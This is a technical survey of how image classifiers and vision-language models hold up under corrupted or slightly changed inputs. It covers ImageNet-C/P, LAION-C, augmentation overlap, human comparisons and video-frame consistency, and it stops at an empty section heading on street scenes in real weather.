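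The mCE averages a classifier's errors relative to AlexNet's, so it differs from the actual error rate. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7%, but multiplying its score on each corruption by AlexNet's error gives an average error of about 61%, ranging from 32% for brightness to 77% for impulse noise. The mCE also gives each corruption the same weight, so frosted glass counts as much as a change in brightness. The benchmark's designers chose this weighting, and testing a classifier for a car or a photo library would require a different one.

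### The results of 2019

| Network | Error on clean photographs | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The error on clean photographs fell by almost half from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but corruption added about as many errors for ResNet-50 as it had for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed.

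That is probably too harsh, because AlexNet's error starts at 43.5% and can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. Under impulse noise AlexNet's error averaged 92.3%, close to the maximum. The relative score therefore favours a weak network under severe corruption. Comparisons between networks of similar accuracy avoid most of this problem, and in these comparisons the later designs did better. ResNeXt-50 was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, but its relative mCE was 16 points lower.

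Running a noise-removal program on images before classification raised ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program also smoothed away detail in images that weren't noisy.

### Label flips in slowly changing pictures

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, consists of the slowly changing image sequences on which Zhang tested the effect of blurring. Each sequence has more than 30 frames. In one type, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. Other types tilt, rotate, rescale or brighten the picture, or add weather, blur or noise. The flip probability, which Zhang also reported, is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the classifier's label changes.

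Noise doesn't build up from frame to frame, so for noise sequences the benchmark compares each noisy frame with the clean photograph rather than with the previous frame. A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbation types.

ResNet-50's flip rate for sideways shifts was 44%, which corresponds to a flip probability of about 4.8%, or roughly 1.5 label changes per 30-step sequence. Since the average is above one, some photographs must have changed label more than once.

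The two benchmarks can rank networks differently. VGG-19 did much worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but its predicted labels flipped slightly less often under shifts. This fits Azulay and Weiss's observation that an older VGG network had smoother responses than newer designs. Flip probability, like other measures of consistency, does not depend on whether the labels are right.

### Early comparisons with people

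Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to identify ten dog breeds in blurred or noisy photographs. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, but people did clearly better on distorted ones, even when the networks had been trained on the same distortion. People and networks also made different mistakes. Noise lowered the networks' accuracy more than blur did, and the opposite was true for people.

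Dodge and Karam showed people the most distorted version of each picture first, to save time and prevent them from remembering the picture. If a person answered correctly, the researchers assumed that the person would also be right on all milder versions and skipped those. They tested the networks in the same way.

This scoring inflates the results at mild levels. Random guessing would score 10% at the strongest of the five levels but 41% at the mildest, where a correct guess at any level earns credit. The bias applies to people and networks alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But the experiment can't show whether a network that recognises a dog in heavy noise also recognises it in light noise.

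Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a larger comparison, with 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 laboratory trials. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as "dog" or "bottle". People did about as well as three standard networks when only the colour changed, and better under nearly all the other distortions. In strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle.

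Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on distorted pictures, and each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. Dodge and Karam's networks had not outperformed people, perhaps because they were trained on only 250 photographs and the human subjects had unlimited time to look.

But training on one distortion did not prepare networks for others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Even networks trained on eight image types at once scored only 11 to 14% on the type of noise left out of their training, compared with about 6% for random guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

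Testers therefore can't safely treat noisy pictures as a single category. A network can be right on most pictures with one kind of noise and wrong on most pictures with another, even if no person would think to test the two separately.

### Gains that depend on the benchmark

Many methods for improving robustness train on altered pictures but leave out the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that this isn't enough, because the altered pictures can still resemble the corruptions. They trained networks on pictures made by overlaying several copies of a photograph. When the copies were slightly shifted, the result resembled motion blur, and the networks handled motion blur much better although they had never trained on it. Changing only the colours of the copies didn't help.

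To measure this overlap, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration t by a list of numbers f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network. The distance between a training method and a corruption c is then

distance = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 random alterations that the method can produce. They use the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. In one experiment, error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

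"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" tested 512 combinations of nine basic image alterations as training augmentations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance between the augmentations and the corruption in feature space went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

If similarity explains the gains, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C's, and adjusted their strength so that an ordinary network made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table gives actual error rates for ResNet-50.

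| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their design or more training data, do not consistently do worse on the new corruptions, so these don't seem harder in general.

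Mintun and colleagues chose unusual new corruptions, including sparkles and checkerboard patterns, so the losses are probably larger than they would be for a typical unfamiliar corruption. Still, 15 corruptions are a very small test set, and Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some dissimilar ones for a final check. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the others for this purpose. The problem remains relevant because data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

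### Adding the depth of the scene

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance to each point in the scene to make corruptions more realistic. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

I = R × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

R is the pixel's clean colour, A the colour of the fog, d the distance and β the fog's thickness. If β is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from a pedestrian 10 metres away gets through, but only 14% of the light from a car at 100 metres. A certificate needs a formula with few variables, like this one, though this one assumes that the fog has even density and that the distance is known for every pixel.

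The benchmark has 20 corruptions. Its motion blur smears near objects more than distant ones, and its defocus blur puts only part of the scene out of focus. ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so another network estimates them. For corruptions shared with ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues used a standard measure of image similarity to match ImageNet-C's average strength at each level.

In most of their experiments, networks estimate the orientation of surfaces rather than name objects. Training on the older, flat corruptions reduced one network's error by 10% on those corruptions but by only 3% on the 3D ones. Adding 3D corruptions to the training increased these reductions to 17% and 12%. However, the 3D training pictures included kinds of blur and lighting that were also in the test, which is the overlap Mintun and colleagues warn about. On a collection of ordinary photographs, the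 extra training made no clear difference.

The two benchmarks gave broadly similar rankings of ImageNet classifiers, though adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much more on the 2D corruptions than on the 3D ones. Kar and colleagues compared their defocus blur with blur from commercial image-editing software, and the network's errors under the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. This result supports the simulation of blur but not of fog, for which footage from real roads is the better test.

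### What an average over severities hides

The invented network above had errors of 32%, 38%, 48%, 56% and 71% in fog. Another network with errors of 24%, 25%, 26%, 75% and 95% would get the same corruption error, because both sets of errors add up to 245. The second network would be unaffected by light fog and almost useless in thick fog.

Comparisons between methods can depend on how severe the corruption is. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), the training method PRIME's advantage over DeepAugment on ImageNet was concentrated at severity levels 4 and 5, where it led by 3.4 and 5.5 points. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) compared how far off networks' wrong answers were. On this measure, an ordinary network did best for 11 of 19 corruptions at level 1, but at level 5 a network trained on the relations between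 categories beat it for 15 of the 19.

Error rates for each level don't show which photographs a network gets wrong. If it gets 30% wrong at level 2 and 40% at level 3, the 40% may include all of the original 30% or none of them.

If, as Dodge and Karam assumed, a classifier that fails on a photograph at one level also fails at every higher level, then a correct answer at level 5 means it would also be correct at the four milder levels. If the classifier can fail at one level and succeed at a higher one, a tester has to check every level and could still miss failures between them.

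Some recoveries are likely. A network that labels almost everything a bottle in strong noise will be right about photographs of bottles, including any that it got wrong in moderate noise. The benchmark counts these answers as correct even though the network hasn't recognised the bottles. Rotation also produces recoveries. Engstrom and colleagues found a photograph that was misclassified at one angle but classified correctly at a larger one.

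Several studies come close to testing this photograph by photograph:

- *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which uses microscope images of tissue, compares a network's confidence in one image at two severity levels. Confidence ought to fall as the image gets worse, but the comparison doesn't show whether the label is right.
- *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates questions that a model answered correctly on the clean image from those it got wrong. Stronger corruption did more damage to the correct answers, but it also moved some of the wrong ones towards the right answer. This suggests that recoveries happen, though the starting point is the clean image rather than the next milder level.
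- Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, question the assumption that stronger corruption is always harder. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine vision-language models by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by 1.6. That shows how poorly severity labels compare across corruptions, not that a model recovers as one corruption gets stronger.

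The severity scale complicates such a test. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the levels of ImageNet-C-style corruptions are unevenly spaced when measured by how much they distort the image, and for some corruptions the measured distortion doesn't rise regularly. A classifier could therefore get a photograph wrong at level 2 and right at level 3 because the image is hardly more distorted. Using five levels also leaves the severities between them untested. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) tested a continuous range and found no network that fully matched people in both accuracy and consistency across the whole range.

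ImageNet-C includes every photograph at all five severity levels, so it can be used to test directly whether a network that misclassifies a photograph at one level stays wrong at higher levels. Across the five levels, there are 32 possible sequences of right and wrong answers. In only six of them does the network never return to the right answer after an error, so counting the photographs that follow the other 26 would show how often it recovers. Some recoveries could still be due to chance, for example if the cloud at level 3 happened to leave a pedestrian's face clear. A stricter test would keep the same cloud or noise pattern for each photograph, increase only its strength, and repeat the count with several patterns.

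## Corruption tests on models trained on web images

ImageNet-C tested networks under unfamiliar conditions because most networks of its time had been trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Web-scale models are trained on images that people have already compressed, blurred and brightened. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. A web-scale model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions, and still fail on new ones.

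This exposure explanation fits Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks beat people on the kind of noise they were trained on but did little better than chance on a similar-looking kind. But finding corrupted images in a training set doesn't show how much they helped. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without those images. Li, Klein and colleagues instead tested existing models on distortions that should hardly ever occur online.

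### Six artificial distortions

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random blocks of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
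- Luminance Checkerboard alters the brightness of a 14-by-14 grid of squares in a checkerboard pattern.

The benchmark applies every distortion at five levels to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which makes 131,040 pictures. A model has to assign each picture to one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would score about 6%.

To check that the distortions are unfamiliar, Li, Klein and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's features in two collections of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also performed much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C.

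Neither result separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of lost image content, because LAION-C's distortions also destroy more of the picture. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest. The designers also set the top level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. The best argument for unfamiliarity as a cause is probably still how odd the distortions look.

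ImageNet-C still has some use for comparing models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the same model ranked higher on both in about 83% of pairs.

### Training on the distortions

A model could score low because nothing recognisable is left in the picture. Li, Klein and colleagues tested this by taking a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images and training it further on about 336,000 distorted photographs.

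| Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Most of the distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the category. The exact gains for two distortions are uncertain because the paper's figures for each level don't match these averages. Those figures average 45% before training and 61% after for Stickers, and 12% before and 90% after for Geometric Shapes.

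The same experiment gives some support to the exposure explanation. Accuracy under Vertical Lines rose by 42 points while accuracy on unmodified pictures hardly changed, so a high score on a distortion can come from training on it. But training on hundreds of thousands of deliberately distorted pictures is much stronger exposure than seeing the occasional blurred photograph in a web collection.

### Models against people

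Nineteen people gave 11,400 responses in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on a category. Li, Klein and colleagues compared these people with 58 vision models and two multimodal models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002). The table shows average accuracy over the five levels. The two EVA models are large vision transformers that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images.

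| | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
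| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and were far ahead on the other three. Models have improved greatly since 2018, when Geirhos and colleagues' networks mostly failed on noise left out of their training. EVA-G beats the average person by 20 points on distortions it has probably never met. Comparing the best of many models with the best of only a few people favours the models, but this can't explain a single model's lead over the average person.

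The lead is less reassuring for Stickers and Geometric Shapes, which hide most of the object. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models use whatever background remains visible. Inferring "fish" from a patch of water counts as correct in these tests, but relying on the background wouldn't help a car tell a street with a pedestrian from an empty one.

Models and people also made their mistakes on different pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

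κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, they should agree on 52% of pictures by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they agree on 70%, κ is about 0.38. The values for models and people stayed below about 0.45. A value of 1 would mean they made errors on exactly the same pictures. Only one person saw each picture, so the experiment can't show how well two people would have agreed.

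On LAION-C, models trained on more web data didn't always score higher. A base-size vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's larger edition scored 47.1%. Another whose training included two billion web images scored 36.4%, though it used coarser patches. A base-size ConvNeXt trained on the same web data scored 42.3%. The largest ConvNeXt reached 54.8%, so size seems to help.

### Everyday edits to CLIP and DINOv2 inputs

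Most pictures on the web have been compressed or had their brightness adjusted, not put through a mosaic filter. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine milder and more familiar changes to the inputs of four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models. They measured how far each change moved the embedding, the model's representation of the image scaled to length 1.

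Their first measure takes the two versions of a picture with the least similar embeddings:

cosine measure = (1 − smallest cosine similarity between two versions) / 2

The second is half the largest distance between two versions, which Liu and colleagues prove is always the square root of the first. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions. All three are 0 if the embedding never moves. If three versions are spread evenly around a circle, the cosine measure is 0.75 and the radius is 1. Liu and colleagues prefer the radius because an even spread gets the worst possible score. They estimate it from five evenly spaced strengths of each change, since using more made little difference.

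Neither family was more robust to every corruption. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for DINOv2's ViT-L model and 0.084 for CLIP's, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2's and 0.108 for CLIP's. Comparing radii between families is also risky because the embeddings of unrelated pictures may typically lie closer together in one model than in another, and a movement of 0.1 matters more where they are close.

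The effect on labels is easier to interpret. CLIP chose the category name whose embedding was closest to the picture's, while a trained classifier added to DINOv2 chose its labels. The table gives accuracy on unmodified pictures and how many points it fell under each change. Food101 is a collection of food photographs.

| | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
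| Unmodified | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 |
| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Elastic distortion | −4.9 | −1.6 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| Fog | −2.4 | −0.5 | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
| Frosted glass | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |

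Liu and colleagues call the models "generally non-robust", which seems harsh for DINOv2 on ImageNet, where no change to the images lowered its score by more than 4.4 points. But these drops are averages over a range of strengths, and they don't show how many predicted labels changed.

Average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. A tester could therefore use the radius, which can be calculated without correct labels, to find groups of pictures that a classifier is likely to do badly on, but not to tell which individual pictures it will mislabel.

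Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to keep its embeddings stable under JPEG compression. Compression then shifted the embeddings less, and accuracy on unmodified images barely changed. This helps when the type of corruption is known in advance, but the model was again trained on the same corruption used to test it.

### Average accuracy in multimodal models

Saxena and colleagues tested open multimodal models from 2025 and early 2026 under 133 corrupted settings. Their main comparison covers nine models: Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 with 4, 8 and 14 billion, Molmo2 with 4 and 8 billion, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They also ran each model without an image, because a model that answers from the question alone will look perfectly robust to image corruption.

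If a model scores 88% with the image, 40% without it and 64% with a corrupted image, the image adds 48 points and corruption removes half of that gain. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, images added 46.7 points on average. On the more academic MMMU-Pro, they added only 11.9. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored slightly higher on average with MMMU-Pro's corrupted images than with the clean ones, but this is little evidence of how well it perceives images.

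On MMBench, 64% to 90% of mild corruptions, depending on the model, lowered the score by at most one point. The exceptions were mostly changes that move or resample pixels. The worst setting for each model lowered its score by 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such changes disturb a vision transformer's patches, while noise and compression leave the patch layout intact.

Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. As with rotated images, some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable, because the benchmark keeps the original label.

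Frosted-glass blur harmed model performance most at its lowest level and least at its highest. Either performance partly recovers as the blur gets stronger, or the levels are not ordered by difficulty for the models.

Specialised models have similar problems. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 40 kinds of change to medical images and tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 1.5. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance as fully fine-tuned models.

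Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, propose a remedy for open LLaVA-type models. During training, they hide parts of the model's internal representation of the image or add noise to them, and the model learns to restore them. They report higher accuracy under both moderate and severe corruption. Because the noise is added to the representation rather than the pixels, this exposes the model to the test corruptions less directly than training on noisy photographs would.

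### Answers that change when the light does

Wani and colleagues found that small shifts can change many answers while accuracy stays level. Jung, Jeong and colleagues looked for such changes in newer models in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026). They made pictures slightly brighter or darker, by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6, and asked the models questions from M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about images.

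| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are almost equally accurate, but Claude's answers changed more than twice as often. If both columns describe the same questions, Claude's initial answer was wrong for at most 8.2% of the pictures, so its answer must have gone from right to wrong for at least 13.5%, compared with at least 2.8% for GPT-5.5.

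These rates probably overstate the effect of a single change of exposure. When Jung and colleagues built their benchmark, they tried up to 15 random variations of a picture to find one that changed the model's answer. On M3CoT, 49% of these searches succeeded for Qwen and 63% for Gemma, very close to the rates in the table, so an answer seems to count as changed if any of several variations changed it. Some of the changes for GPT-5.5 and Claude may also have occurred because hosted models' answers ordinarily vary between runs.

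Small differences have more chances to change a long answer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text for two nearly identical pictures until it wrote "a new task" in one answer and "another task" in the other. The rest of each answer built on those different words, and the conclusions differed. In the two open models, the probabilities of the two most likely next words differed by less than 0.3 at 93% of the points where answers diverged, but at only 12% of other points.

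Jung and colleagues use this gap in a method that adjusts the model's internal state only when two words are nearly tied. For Qwen under exposure changes on M3CoT, it restored 64.5% of the changed answers. It also changed 12.6% of the answers to unmodified pictures, which is a serious drawback when most inputs are uncorrupted. The method restores the original answer even if that answer was wrong, and it needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and kind of change.

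### How far scale has helped

Large models with broad training have clearly higher average accuracy under corruption than ImageNet-era networks, but it is much less clear that scale itself is the reason. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the larger CLIP models generally had less stable embeddings than the smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model had more stable ones. The tests compared only three pairs of models, but they show that larger models are not always more stable.

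Size made little difference among Saxena and colleagues' multimodal models, and model family mattered more. On MMBench, 3.8%, 5.3% and 3.8% of settings made the three sizes of Qwen3-VL lose more than a tenth of their accuracy, compared with 9.8%, 8.3% and 9.0% for InternVL3.5. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 84 CLIP models in which architecture also strongly affected sensitivity to blur, and a benchmark in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

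Learning to fill in hidden parts of an image may have helped the EVA models on LAION-C, but *REOBench* (2025), which tests models for satellite and aerial images, reports particularly large drops in performance for models trained that way. Models that also learned from text had smaller drops.

The evidence that scale stabilises individual answers is even weaker. Under one-pixel shifts, DINOv2's labels were no more stable than those of an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed fewer answers than the two open models, which would be expected because they are right more often, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is too large for their accuracy to explain. Their developers don't publish their sizes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of training. Testing several sizes of one model family with the same exposure changes, and repeating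 runs on the unmodified pictures, would separate them better.

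## Evidence from video, bad weather and cars on the road

In most of the tests so far, software moved, rotated or corrupted a photograph. Video provides slight variants without editing, because the camera or the object usually moves a little between frames.

### Neighbouring frames of a video

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one frame at random from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after, or about 0.3 seconds either way. Fast motion can make even frames this close look quite different, so four people compared 71,660 pairs of frames and rejected those with significant motion, blur or change of background. They also rejected pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. About 81% of the pairs passed.

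The table compares accuracy on the chosen frame with the share of videos in which the network classified every similar nearby frame correctly. The second figure is a worst-case accuracy, measured over real frames instead of grid points.

| Network | Videos | Chosen frame | Every nearby frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,109 from ImageNet-Vid | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained further on video | same | 80.8% | 65.7% |
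| ResNet-152, trained further on video | same | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,030 from YouTube-BB | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained further on video | same | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, trained further on video | same | 92.9% | 84.7% |

On the ImageNet-Vid videos, at least 22% of the frames that the ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly had a very similar neighbour that it got wrong. Further training on video frames made the model much more accurate on these videos, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points when a frame counted as correct only if the model also got its similar neighbours right.

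Shankar and colleagues considered whether video compression might have damaged some frames. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures still fell from 68.8% to 53.2%, so unfamiliarity with compression is probably not the main cause. Large changes that the reviewers should have caught don't explain much of the gap either. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid, the gap was 16.2 points before human review and 14.6 after.

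They also tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision, which rewards correct boxes and penalises false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score. A detector built on ResNet-50 scored 62.8 on the chosen frames and 48.8 on the worst frames nearby. The score still fell from 76.6 to 64.2 when labels were ignored, so the detector was often misplacing or missing the object as well as misnaming it.

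These results show that classifiers can give different answers for similar pictures even without artificial edits. They can't show how much of this comes from aliasing, because position, angle, lighting, blur and compression can all change at once between two frames.

### Failures concentrated in a few videos

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) found a much smaller effect in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*. They took 56,209 frames from a collection of 210,000 videos and measured how often a network that classified one frame correctly also classified a neighbouring frame correctly. According to Shankar and colleagues' summary, the best networks lost about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

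The studies differ mainly in how they measure errors. Gu and colleagues measured average accuracy on neighbouring frames, while Shankar and colleagues counted a video as a failure if the classifier got any of about 20 neighbouring frames wrong. Similarly, random sampling of rotations measures average accuracy, while a grid search counts an image as a failure if the classifier gets any of the tested rotations wrong.

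The two results together suggest that errors are concentrated in a minority of videos, in which the network fails on perhaps a quarter of the frames. If a network failed independently on 3% of neighbouring frames, it would fail on at least one of 20 frames in about 46% of videos. The ResNet-152 trained further on YouTube-BB did so in only about 11% of the videos where it got the chosen frame right, counting the frames before human review, as Gu and colleagues did. The estimate of a quarter is rough because the two teams used different networks. Neither team reports how many frames in a row a network got wrong, which matters a great deal for a car.

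Gu and colleagues also measured how much the pixels changed. In frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any colour value averaged 213 out of 255. Research on adversarial attacks usually allows changes of up to 16. Of the pairs of frames on which a network went from right to wrong, fewer than 0.01% stayed within that limit, so a proof that a label stays the same under every change within the limit would apply to almost none of these failures.

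### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural changes?

Testers could use edited pictures, which are easy to make, if robustness to them predicted robustness to real changes. Across 24 networks, Gu and colleagues found that robustness across video frames had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to small shifts and 0.96 with robustness to changes in colour saturation. The correlation was 0.65 for Gaussian noise, 0.40 for JPEG compression and −0.10 for pixelation.

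The high correlations may partly reflect overall accuracy, because more accurate networks did better on video, shifts and colour changes. Half of the 24 networks also had the advantage of earlier training on ImageNet.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two. They first used 78 ordinary ImageNet networks to work out what accuracy on a new test set to expect from a given accuracy on the standard one. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

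effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy expected from the standard set

Suppose ordinary networks that score 76% on the standard set score 63% on the new one. A network that scores 76% on the standard set and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 points. Another network that scores 66% on the new set only because it is better at classifying pictures in general has an effective robustness of zero.

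Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks. One of their natural test sets was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers had collected to try to reproduce the ImageNet test set. Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to colour corruptions was only weakly related to robustness across video frames, which disagrees with the results of Gu and colleagues.

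Averaging results over many corruptions may hide a few that are useful for predicting natural robustness. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur predicted the natural results better than most other corruptions, though training on either did not make networks substantially more robust to new datasets. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a method for selecting corruptions and reports that the selected sets predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks. These sets would still need to be tested on kinds of natural change that were not used to choose them.

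Effective robustness alone isn't enough to choose a network by. On the ImageNet-Vid videos, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their baseline accuracy predicted. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst nearby frames than a ResNet-50 without that training, because their baseline accuracy was much lower.

More training data was the main exception to the poor results, but the gains were small and uneven. A network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same collection did slightly worse than expected. These tests predate CLIP, for which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported much larger gains on several natural test sets in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. In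 *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) attribute such gains mainly to the diversity of the training images.

Taori and colleagues used no natural test set made up of bad-weather photographs. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore weak evidence of whether a network that is accurate on images with simulated fog will also be accurate on images with real fog.

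### Street scenes in real weather

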